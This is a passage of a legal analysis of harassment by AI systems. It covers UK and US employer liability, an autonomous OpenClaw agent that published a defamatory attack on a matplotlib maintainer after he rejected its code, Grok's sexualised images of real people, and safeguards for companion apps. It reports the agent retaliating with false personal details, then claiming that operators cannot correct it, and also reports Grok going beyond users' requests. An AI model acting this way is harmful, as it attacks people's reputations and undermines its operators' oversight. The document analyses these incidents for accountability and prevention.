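There are good reasons for this view. A company can act only through people and equipment, and English law has long accepted that equipment can be enough. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971), a driver made a contract with a car park through an automatic ticket machine, and nobody suggested that the absence of an employee meant the company had made no offer. If an HR system automatically cut someone's pay, the employer could hardly deny having cut it. It would be strange to treat the pay cut as the employer's act but not the insulting message announcing it.

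The ticket machine did exactly what its owner had set it up to do, whereas no employer intends a scheduling assistant to proposition staff. This objection is mostly about intent, which the effect test does not consider.

A more serious objection comes from the Act's structure. An employer can rely on the defence of having taken all reasonable steps when it is liable for its employees' conduct, but not for its own. If every message from a tool were the employer's own conduct, a careful employer would have this defence when a human supervisor harassed someone but not when its software did. A judge might well think that Parliament can't have intended this. The worker could reply that an employer has much more control over software than over people, since it can read every message, change the settings or switch the system off. A court would also still have to find that it was reasonable for the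 message to have the effect the worker complains of, which would remove many trivial cases.

The own-conduct view is most convincing when the tool does part of the employer's job. When a system allocates shifts, appraises work and issues warnings, its messages to staff carry the employer's authority. The view is less convincing when an employee opens a general-purpose assistant to tidy up a spreadsheet and it unexpectedly produces a sexual remark. The employer supplied that assistant too, but nobody would take the remark for a message from management.

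How the worker describes the complaint also matters, as it did for Luka's users. A worker who says the company runs a supervisor that makes sexual comments to staff is complaining about something the employer does. If the worker says instead that the company ignored complaints about the software, the complaint is about a failure to act, which English courts have made a difficult basis for a claim.

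### Harassment by outsiders

The leading case on failures to act is Unite the Union v Nailard (2018). Ms Nailard worked for the union as a regional officer, and elected workplace representatives, who were not its employees, harassed her because she was a woman. The Court of Appeal held the union liable for their harassment because they were its agents. But it rejected the claim that the union's paid officials had harassed her merely by failing to protect her. Their inaction would be harassment only if their own reasons for it related to her sex, so incompetence or laziness was not enough.

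Parliament has now changed the rule on harassment by third parties. Under section 21 of the Employment Rights Act 2025, which amends the Equality Act, an employer "must not permit a third party to harass" an employee. An employer permits harassment if it happens in the course of the employee's work and the employer "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The government has confirmed that the change takes effect on 30 October 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *New Harassment And Trade Union-related Rights And Duties Will Come Into Force* (2026). A complaint about events before then has to rely on the old law.

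Brightmine's *Liability for third-party harassment and duty to take all reasonable steps* explains that the new duty covers every kind of harassment under the Equality Act, sexual or not. Employees can bring a tribunal claim for a breach of it alone, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*. Acas' guidance for employers, *Third party harassment*, lists customers, patients, contractors and members of the public among possible third parties, and notes that they may harass someone online. A customer who uses an image generator to humiliate a shop assistant therefore easily falls within the duty. Smith's scammers might too, if a British court accepted that they had harassed her in the course of her work. She would have a reasonable argument, because they were exploiting her fame as a broadcaster and writing to her viewers.

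A vendor's AI system can't be a third party under section 21, which defines a third party as "a person" other than the employer or its employees. A company is a person in law, so the vendor can be a third party, but the worker then has to show that the vendor harassed her. Wrigleys doubt that merely supplying a tool is enough.

Her case is stronger if the vendor hosts the system and sends each message from its own servers. She could then argue that the vendor harassed her and that her employer permitted it by renewing the subscription after she complained. If the court accepts this, she has someone to sue, and the employer can still use its reasonable-steps defence. A judge may be more comfortable with that result than with either extreme of the own-conduct debate.

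The worker might also argue that the vendor is the employer's agent, as the claimant does in *Mobley*. Under the Equality Act, an employer is liable for what an agent does with its authority, and it can't use the reasonable-steps defence for an agent's acts. But the employer will reply that it authorised the vendor to schedule shifts, not to insult anyone.

The vendor and the employer can belong to the same group, as xAI and X did in July 2025. That month xAI's chatbot Grok posted sexually explicit remarks about Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, in replies to users on X. She announced her resignation the next day, in a statement that didn't mention the posts. For an employee in that position, X would be the employer and xAI the vendor. Under the British rule, she could argue that xAI was the third party and that X could have stopped Grok posting on its own platform. The companies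 would answer that users had prompted the remarks. Even so, an employer that left the bot running after seeing the first such post would find it hard to show that it had taken all reasonable steps.

### The American split over outsiders

The United States has a similar rule on paper. Under a regulation from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, an employer may be responsible for sexual harassment by non-employees if it "knows or should have known" of the conduct and fails to correct it. Most federal appeals courts apply the same standard.

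The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, broke with it in Bivens v. Zep (2025). Dorothy Bivens, a sales representative for a cleaning-products company, argued that a client's behaviour had created a hostile environment for which the company was responsible (Readler, 2025). The court disagreed. As Littler explains, it reasoned that an employer is responsible for its staff because they are its agents, but a customer is not its agent, so the law has no way to treat the customer's intent as the employer's. To be liable, the employer must itself have intended the harassment, which Proskauer reports means either wanting it to happen or being substantially certain that the employer's actions would result in it.

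Sullivan & Cromwell's *Sixth Circuit Departs from Circuit Weight of Authority* (2025) notes that the Sixth Circuit openly departed from EEOC guidelines and most other circuits. In November a federal judge in Philadelphia predicted that the Third Circuit would adopt the same test, and the claimant appealed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Employer Liability for Clients’ Harassment Approaches High Court*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Bivens's case on 20 April 2026, as Law360's *Dorothy Bivens, Petitioner v. ZEP, Inc* records. FordHarrison's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review in Bivens v. Zep* (2026) points out that this leaves no single national standard.

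| Where | When an employer answers for an outsider's harassment |
|---|---|
| Britain, before the new duty | If the outsider was its agent, or if its own reasons for doing nothing related to a protected characteristic |
| Britain, under section 21 | If it failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Most American federal appeal courts | If it knew or should have known and did not correct it |
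| Sixth Circuit | If it wanted the harassment or was substantially certain of it |

This is a problem for Smith, because Nashville is in the Sixth Circuit and the people who made the images were outsiders. To hold Scripps responsible for the scammers, she will probably have to show that it wanted them to harass her or was substantially certain that its own actions would lead to the harassment. Scripps plainly gained nothing from the scam. She would do better to present the managers' alleged response as part of the sexist treatment she says she received inside the station. Pearson doesn't have this problem, because he alleges that people in his own agency made the video.

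Bivens should be less of an obstacle when the harasser is the employer's own software. The court excused employers because customers are, as Proskauer puts it, outside their chain of control, but an employer configures its software and can turn it off. Even if a court treated the vendor's system like a customer, the "substantially certain" standard might not be hard to meet after many complaints. Software left on the same settings will very likely do the same thing again, whereas a customer might not.

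On 22 January 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2-1 to rescind its main guidance on harassment, approved in 2024 (EEOC, 2026). The announcement offered no replacement. The chair, Andrea Lucas, stressed that this "does not give employers license to engage in unlawful harassment", and she is right that Title VII and the court decisions still apply. But employers have lost a set of worked examples. The guidance also covered online harassment, as the commissioner who voted to keep it pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees*. The regulation on non-employees is separate from the guidance, and Law360 reported in February that the agency was trying to get courts to return to the older standard.

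### When harassment law does not fit

Wrigleys suggest health and safety law as an alternative. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health (including mental health), safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies whether a person, a machine or a badly designed rota causes the harm. Nobody has to identify a harasser, and the worker doesn't need a protected characteristic.

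The worker can't sue for a breach of that general duty. The Health and Safety Executive or a local council enforces it, and can order changes or prosecute. To get compensation, the worker has to prove negligence, which normally requires a recognised psychiatric illness that the employer could have foreseen. So the health and safety route is fairly good for getting a tool changed but poor for getting compensation. It probably also works better for ten workers with the same complaint than for one, because a regulator with limited staff will look for patterns.

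Automated management can be oppressive without being harassment under section 26. A warehouse system might message a worker forty times a shift to tell him he is too slow and may lose his job. If no message mentions a protected characteristic, section 26 doesn't apply, unless he is slow because of a disability and the messages relate to that. He could still consider several other claims.

- **Protection from Harassment Act 1997:** the messages are certainly a course of conduct, and after *Ferguson* an employer can't rely on the fact that a computer sent them. They would have to be oppressive, though, and a court will accept a fair amount of unpleasant management as normal.
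- **Constructive dismissal:** an employer must not, without proper cause, behave in a way that is likely to destroy the trust between it and the employee. This test suits automated management rather well, because it looks at the likely effect of the employer's conduct. But the worker has to resign to use it, and compensation for unfair dismissal doesn't cover hurt feelings.
- **EU rules on platform work:** Directive 2024/2831 forbids platforms, such as delivery apps, to use automated monitoring or decision-making in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. It also requires measures to protect them from harassment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It doesn't help an ordinary warehouse employee.

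Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) has drafted a bill to address this gap. It would add a rule to section 109 of the Equality Act that any "decision-making" by an AI system that an employer deploys "must be treated as done by the employer". An automated refusal of promotion, for example, would count as the employer's conduct.

It is less clear that the rule would cover harassment, because sending a sexual remark is not an obvious example of decision-making. A court could say that the system decided to send it, but that stretches the meaning of "decided". Another clause in the draft is more useful. If a worker alleges that reliance on an AI system led to a breach of the Act's employment rules, the employer would have to show that no breach occurred, "whether by A or by the artificial intelligence system". Under that wording, a system can itself do what the Act forbids, a possibility the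 current Act doesn't clearly allow for.

An employer that couldn't show this would still have a defence if it had not created or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination before using it to make high-risk decisions, and had put safeguards in place afterwards. This addresses the worry that careful employers would have no defence. But it might excuse an employer too easily if the audit was designed for hiring decisions and never tested how the system talks to people.

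The draft would protect individual employees even more generously, since an employee who relied "to any extent" on an AI decision would not be personally liable. Someone who gives way to a system that management has imposed may deserve that protection, but someone who signs a cruel letter without reading it properly does not. If the draft's definition of decision-making covered such a letter, the manager in the epilepsy example could try to use the clause. The TUC would improve its bill by naming harassing communications and limiting the protection to employees who had no real chance to check the output.

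### What to do with a complaint

Most of these claims depend a good deal on what the employer did after it found out. An employer should start taking these steps on the day it receives a complaint.

1. **Stop the contact.** If a tool is sending the messages, switch it off for that worker, or for everyone if the fault may be general, and have a human manager take over its job. If the suspect is a colleague, separate the two without making the complainant give up her shifts or her post.
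2. **Keep the evidence.** Save the messages, the instructions behind them, the settings, the version and the record of who approved what. Write to the vendor the same day, because its logs may disappear on a schedule. Keep sexual images in one restricted place and don't email them round the investigation team. If an image may show a child, call the police and make no copies.
3. **Find out what people did.** Establish whether a person made the material, sent it on or had no part in it. Metaverse Law recommends forensic analysis and a check of the metadata, along with fairness to the accused as well as the complainant. This is important because people can also fake the evidence. In Baltimore, a school athletic director went to jail for making a deepfake recording in which the principal appeared to make racist remarks, as Bloomberg Government reports.
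4. **Choose an independent investigator.** The manager who bought the tool has an interest in finding that it works. So does the vendor, whose engineers should supply information but shouldn't decide the outcome.
5. **Don't dismiss the complaint because the image is fake or the sender is a machine.** The investigator should ask what the conduct did to the worker and whether it is still going on.
6. **Act on the findings.** That may mean disciplining a colleague, barring a customer, or changing or withdrawing the tool. Stephenson Harwood advise employers to apportion liability in their contracts with third parties, but Wrigleys doubt that suppliers will agree to indemnify them for harassment, so it is unwise to delay a fix in the hope that the vendor will pay.
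7. **Help with outsiders too.** An employer can't discipline an anonymous scammer, but it can report the accounts, warn customers and give the worker time and legal help. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires social media companies to remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request.
8. **Write down what was done and why.** Acas suggests also recording the reasons for rejecting any step as unreasonable. Tell the complainant the result, make sure nobody punishes her for complaining, and ask her again a few weeks later whether the messages have stopped.

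## When the operator answers: agents and public bots that target outsiders

When a stranger's AI agent attacks someone in public, the target may know only the name on the account, whereas an employee knows which company deployed her chatbot. The target has no contract with anyone behind the agent, no subscription to cancel and no settings to change. Most of the evidence is on a computer whose owner he can't identify.

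He does have one advantage over a chatbot's user, because nobody can blame him for choosing the romantic setting, breaking the terms of service or not closing the app.

How far a target's complaint gets depends mostly on who runs the system. In February 2026, an agent attacked a volunteer programmer. One anonymous person had set it up using other people's models and software. Around the same time, Grok was generating images on X that undressed strangers, and Elon Musk's companies ran both the model and the platform.

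### The agent and the rejected code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the incident, explains that volunteers like him were struggling with a surge of poor code from AI tools. Matplotlib had therefore begun to require that a human who understood the code vouch for every new contribution.

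An account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, then offered the project a small speed improvement. It introduced itself as "MJ Rathbun", a scientific coding specialist. The account ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run AI agents on their own computers, often with very little supervision.

Shambaugh closed the request because of the policy and because he had reserved the task for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than the change itself would have taken him. He adds that the maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it anyway.

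The agent replied with a link to a blog post, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time. In the post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent spent about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh and attributed the refusal to "insecurity, plain and simple" and a wish to protect a "little fiefdom". It had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information about him, and included false details. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

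Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for this. He understood at once that the author was a program, he had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to draft a reply the same day. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its blog and not to the full discussion. (This is his impression, not a survey.)

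Then the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, as Shambaugh points out, but at that point they knew only the name of the bot behind the attack itself.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about the work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so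 no single provider saw everything the agent did.

The operator supervised the agent only through messages a few words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its blog post, the operator wrote "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

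The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a text file that OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. The document told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech, and not stand down or let people intimidate it. It set one rule: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

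Shambaugh finds the operator's instruction file remarkably tame, because it was in ordinary English and people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave. The wording is tame, but the operator gave these instructions to a program that could publish to the whole internet without anyone reading its posts first. The operator should not be surprised by a rude post, just as an employer who briefed a new press officer this way should not be surprised by a rude press release.

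### How much the agent did alone

The public evidence establishes what the account did much better than it establishes who decided it.

| Point | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The account submitted code, posted the attack and later apologised | Public posts and GitHub records | Documented |
| It was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in | Activity data that Shambaugh compiled | Documented |
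| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | The operator's anonymous statement | Plausible but unverified |
| The soul document is genuine | The operator and the agent posted matching text, though the agent's copy lacks the last lines | Probable, but the operator had access to both sources |
| The agent had rewritten parts of the document itself | OpenClaw allows this, and the operator did not know when two of the lines appeared | Unknown |

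Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The 59 hours are good evidence against a human posing as an AI, since people have to sleep, but much weaker evidence against the operator's involvement, since sending an agent one sentence takes only a moment.

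Other details favour the operator's account. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had set out to cause trouble. The operator's own writing is full of spelling mistakes and sounds nothing like the attack. However, one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but a lawyer would certainly ask about it.

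Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people assume, since either way someone can now easily produce personal attacks in bulk. One reader commented under his last post that a stalker had sent some 300 bots to insult her. Nobody has confirmed her story, but it is the kind of misuse he fears. His argument is persuasive as a matter of policy, but the difference between his 75% and his 20% may decide a legal claim, because several laws require intent.

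### Was it harassment?

The Equality Act would not help Shambaugh even if everyone involved lived in Britain. The discrimination alleged in the agent's post was against a program, which has no protected characteristics. Nothing in the passages Shambaugh quotes relates to his own race, sex or any other protected characteristic, and the operator was neither his employer nor a business serving him.

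The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 comes closer to applying, since anyone can rely on it. The Act requires a course of conduct, and one post is not normally enough. Here there were two posts and a comment advertising the first, though a judge might treat them as a single outburst. It is also doubtful that they were oppressive enough, given that Shambaugh himself wrote "I can handle a blog post".

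His strongest argument would concern what the operator knew, at least in the later period. Before publication, the operator had only the instructions to go on. Once the agent had reported the angry reaction, a reasonable person would have read the blog, so the six days that followed look much worse for the operator than the first eight hours. Under the U.S. federal stalking law, he would have to prove intent, so he would need evidence that the operator directed the attack.

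### Defamation as the better claim

Defamation law, which protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, suits this kind of attack better. A single publication is enough, and the target needs neither a protected characteristic nor a relationship with the publisher.

In England, a defamation claimant does not normally have to prove that the publisher meant harm or was careless. American law requires fault, and how much depends on who the target is. A private person must usually show at least negligence, under Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974). Letting a program publish unchecked claims about real people seems careless, so Shambaugh would have a fair case on negligence.

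If a court decided that he was a public figure, even just for this controversy, he would have to show that the operator knew the statements were false or had serious doubts about them. An operator who never read the post had no such doubts, so the rule perversely gives operators more protection the less they supervise. Henderson and colleagues propose judging AI defamation by precautions instead of state of mind, which would remove this problem.

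Most of the passages Shambaugh quotes are opinions about his motives, such as that he is insecure, and nobody can prove these false. He would have to base his claim on the false details and show that they damaged him.

English law protects honest opinion too, but section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 generally withdraws the defence if the defendant did not hold the opinion. An operator who hadn't read the agent's post can hardly claim to have held its opinions. The Act has a separate rule for people who publish another person's statement, but an agent isn't a person. A judge could instead treat the post as the operator's own statement, which would leave the operator without the defence. That seems fair when the operator chose not to read the post before the agent published it.

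Under the same Act, the claimant must show that publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Shambaugh would probably struggle to show this because he replied quickly and won a lot of public support, so defamation is the better claim here but still not a good one. A teacher would have a far stronger claim if an agent falsely accused her of hurting a child and her school suspended her. She would need to act quickly, because the time limit in England is normally one year and she might spend months of it finding out whom to sue.

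### Four parties who might have stopped it

| Party | Control over the agent | Knowledge of the attack | Ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set its goals, its accounts and how closely anyone watched it | Knew about the complaints, and could have read the post at any time | Could switch off the agent and delete the post |
| OpenClaw's authors | Wrote the default soul document and let agents edit it | No sign of any at the time | Almost none over copies already installed |
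| Model developers | Trained the models' general behaviour | At most partial, because the operator switched models | Could cut off a model they hosted, but not one running on someone else's machine |
| GitHub | Hosted the account and its activity | From the first report it received | Could hide the post or suspend the account |

The operator is the most at fault by every measure. The agent later posted a comment arguing that an operator can't correct an agent the way a manager corrects an employee, and can only add a note to its instructions. That is wrong, because an operator can also turn the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the account stopped posting.

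The operator's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would excuse behaviour of an unforeseeable kind. But a cruel post about a named person is a fairly predictable result of instructions to blog often, call things out and never back down. Anyone who sets up such an agent after February 2026 will find the defence harder to use. In California, a defendant who used an AI system can't simply plead that it acted by itself.

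OpenClaw's developers have a weaker connection to what the agent did. In the default file, they tell an agent "You're becoming someone" and invite it to rewrite the text as it learns who it is. This makes unplanned personality changes more likely, which is a fair criticism of the design. But the developers could not see this agent, and people had already put the software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer fits them better than it fits most AI companies.

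Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for one through their websites. A commenter on his blog objected that nobody would ask so crudely. They would ask for an emotional reply to discrimination, which sounds much more innocent. The commenter has a point, and it limits what a model's developer can be expected to catch from one request. More can be expected of a developer that hosts the model and receives a complaint with the account details.

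Only the operator could have acted faster than GitHub. In the United States, Section 230 would probably have protected GitHub from a defamation claim even if it had done nothing, because the post came from someone else. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. For most targets, though, the best result would be for the host to hide the attack from the public and keep a copy.

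If the operator had stayed hidden, the rules on dividing a loss would have decided whether Shambaugh or the other parties bore the operator's share, but only if Shambaugh had a valid claim against one of those parties. On these facts, he probably had none.

### Grok: one group in control

In Grok's case, Musk's companies held nearly all the roles that were split among unrelated parties in the Rathbun incident. His AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed Grok and wrote its instructions, and Grok published its posts on his platform, X.

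Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit reported in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A user could take a stranger's photo and ask for a version without her clothes. The research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it studied from the week after Christmas, Computer Weekly reports. Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women. Users also made at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

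By January there was an international outcry, and Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Non-paying users could then no longer make or edit images with it. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

### What users asked for and what Grok added

Users asked for many of these images, so unlike Replika's advances, those images were not harassment initiated by the system. But Grok sometimes went further than the request, as when it returned a nude image to someone who had asked for a bikini. It is hard to blame the user for what Grok added unless the user saw the result and shared it anyway.

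The AI Forensics figure doesn't show how often this happened, because it describes what was in the pictures and not how far they departed from the requests. A target may be able to check her own case easily if the request was public on X, since it may still be in the thread beside the image. If the requester used the separate Grok app, the target will probably need the company's records.

Even when Grok did exactly what the user asked, the company had decided which requests it would accept. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone underage. Like the soul document, these were a few lines of plain English, but they governed a product for tens of millions of people, and the company had staff to test them. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety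 team had two or three members for most of 2025.

The company blames users. It says that sexual images of children, and explicit images of real people made without consent, have no place on Grok, and that people who try to create them should be prosecuted. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such case. At the time, the company was also defending suits that argued that it was responsible. It has now sued at least three users. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocks this in its headline, but the user and the company can both be responsible. A man who asks for an abusive picture of a child is guilty even if the safeguards were poor, and his guilt does not excuse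 a company that could have refused the request.

### The woman in the picture

Under the Equality Act, a woman who has never used X or Grok is an outsider, as Shambaugh was. If she does use X, she has a better argument because she is a customer. But an Irish company provides X in Britain, so the exemption for online services from the European Economic Area could defeat her claim against that company. She might then have to argue that the American company behind Grok was serving her too.

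The 1997 Act is more promising, even for a single public image. By mid-January 2026, the companies could not credibly claim not to know what Grok was producing.

Defamation is the better claim for Shambaugh but a poor one for the woman in the Grok picture. Everyone who reads the thread can see that Grok made the picture on request, so nobody believes she posed for it. She is complaining of degradation, which doesn't require a false statement. Defamation becomes useful only if someone passes the picture off as real.

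### Lawsuits and regulators

| Who acted | What it concerns | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Oregon | Separate suits under state consumer protection laws | Filed on 23 November |
| A survivor of child sexual abuse | Proposed class action in a California federal court | Allegations |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | X's duties to deal with illegal content | Open, with no finding |
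| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | Pending |

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. It accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, including in January, when X announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Users could allegedly still do it through the separate app and website. A court can test this allegation fairly easily by comparing the announcement with what the app did on the same day. However, the suit aims to protect consumers from misleading claims and from exposure to harmful images. The women in the pictures may not have been consumers, and civil penalties normally go to the state.

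The claimant in the California case goes further, alleging that xAI knowingly allowed the images and then used them to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the claimant proves this, xAI will find it very hard to describe Grok as a neutral tool in its users' hands.

In Britain, Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the regulator set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was largely unrelated to Grok. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine the company £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block access to X.

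Ofcom's powers over an AI image depend on whether it stays in the app that made it or is posted on a social network. The law treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other content the user posts, according to Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover that form of generation.

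The European case depends partly on X's risk assessments. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission lets a platform leave out its own chatbot, the duty won't mean much. She also wonders whether the EU needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December, or should have enforced the rules it already had.

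*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to want both. It reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, which found that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, where the EU's strictest platform duties do not apply. Enforcing those duties against X would not affect these sites. The paper's headline figure is that 50 members, including about one in six of the women, are linked to deepfake pornography, but the search found live manipulated images of only eight. Many of the others were named on pages that advertised deepfake tools, or in old search results.

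Shultz and colleagues also note that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas Britain now has a 48-hour limit, as the US does. For a woman who wants a picture taken down, a deadline is more useful than a fine on X two years later, but she still has to find the picture before she can report it.

### Identifying operators without exposing them all

X and its owners are easy to name, but Shambaugh writes that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent like MJ Rathbun is running on. OpenClaw required no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, asked only for an unverified X account. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner, with platforms obliged to enforce them.

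The mildest rule would require an account to disclose that it is automated. This would burden legitimate operators very little and would help targets somewhat. Because Shambaugh knew that a program had written the attack on him, he did not have to worry that its author was an obsessive who might come and hurt him. But disclosure alone would not tell a target whom to sue.

At the other extreme, every agent could display its operator's real name. That would make it easier to sue operators, but it would also expose a student whose bot fixes typos, or a dissident whose bot publishes what officials spend. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator and kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Public names would make witch hunts routine, including some against operators who had made honest mistakes.

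The platform would do better to hold operators' verified contact details and release them only under a court order. Courts already handle such requests about anonymous human writers, and the same safeguards would suit operators. English judges can order a company to identify a wrongdoer who used its service, and many American courts first require the claimant to produce some evidence, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech.

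In English defamation law, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 also creates a useful incentive by giving websites a conditional defence for posts written by others. If the target complains and can't identify the author, the website keeps the defence only if it follows a set procedure, which includes contacting the author and taking the post down if the author doesn't reply. The author's name need not become public. A similar rule for agents would let operators stay anonymous as long as they answered complaints.

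An operator can prove they control an agent without giving their name. When Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, he suggested that they send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Platforms could use a similar method to check that a complaint had reached the right person.

Some malicious operators will evade the duty by giving false details or moving to sites that don't check. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* supposes that if agents sat actuaries' exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. That is believable for a profession that registers its members, but an open-source project accepts code from strangers. Databases of verified identities can also leak. For both reasons, it makes sense to limit the duty to agents that publish or contact strangers and exempt those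 that only sort their owner's files.

Such a rule would do little against a determined stalker with his own server. It would work much better on someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who seems to have been more careless than malicious and who eventually answered. A formal complaint on the first day would have told them what their agent had published, and they could not have left it running for another six days and then claimed they hadn't read the post.

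## Preventing harassment and showing that reasonable steps were taken

A company's actions before the first complaint can matter as much as its response. A British employer is not liable for harassment by its employees if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it, and the new duty covering harassment by outsiders uses the same test. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. In an American product liability claim, a safer design that the company could have used is evidence that its product was defective.

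Precautions alone are no defence under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, or under the Equality Act if a chatbot's messages count as the company's own conduct. But if the precautions work, the chatbot will send few unwanted messages, and a single advance is much harder to call harassment than repeated advances over a month.

What reasonable care requires of a chatbot company is still unsettled. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) lists this among the reasons people struggle to get redress in Britain. It also leaves careful companies unsure whether they have done enough. Until a court or regulator sets a standard, companies can sensibly start with the complaints about Replika, because they describe specific things that went wrong.

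### What a companion app should do, and what it costs

The app should get the user's consent before it sends anything sexual or romantic. The request should be a plain notice from the app, because a character that asks "may I kiss you?" is already making an advance. A willing user would have to tap once and would perhaps lose some spontaneity. Users who want the chatbot to start such exchanges could choose that in the settings.

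Once a user has said "no" or "stop", sexual content should end for the rest of the conversation, and only the user should be able to bring it back. Companion chats have no natural end, so the refusal still has to apply when the user reopens the app the next day. This is a nuisance for people who write erotic fiction with a chatbot, since their characters may say "stop" when the writer wants to continue. In a romantic mode, the app could pause and ask once, outside the story, whether to carry on. On the "friend" setting, it should end the sexual content without asking.

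Settings should rule content out instead of making it less likely. A persona text can't do this by itself, so separate software has to check each reply against the setting before the user receives it. Replika says on its safety page that it already classifies messages, partly so that replies suit the user's relationship with the chatbot. Users who enjoy a friendship drifting slowly into romance would lose out, because they would have to change the setting, and pay if the romantic one is a paid feature.

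Companies should also take sexual content out of sales prompts. Researchers who studied Replika reviews think charging for sexual roleplay may make the harassment worse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Willing users lose almost nothing if the company removes the blurred selfies, because they can read what a subscription includes. The company loses some sales, so it may need outside pressure to do this.

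Logging is harder to get right because a company needs a record of refusals and what followed, but users who want erotic chat have the most to lose if their conversations leak or a bankrupt company sells them. A reasonable compromise is to log the time, the setting, the model version, the fact that the user refused and the class of the next reply, but not the text. The company could keep the text only briefly, or only when somebody complains. Some companies seem far from doing this. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that Nomi and Chub AI were not checking inputs and outputs across all the relevant kinds of content, and that Chai was not checking outputs.

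Finally, companies should act on complaints. Replika tells users on its website that they can "teach" the chatbot by downvoting bad replies, but a downvote only helps to tune a model that everyone shares. When a user reports unwanted sexual content, the company should change that user's own chat at once and pass the report to a member of staff if the problem continues. McGlynn and colleagues also want companies to publish their response rates and to stop users' approval from reinforcing harmful replies. Stopping that reinforcement could make a shared model blander for people who like it flirtatious, unless the company trains the romantic mode separately.

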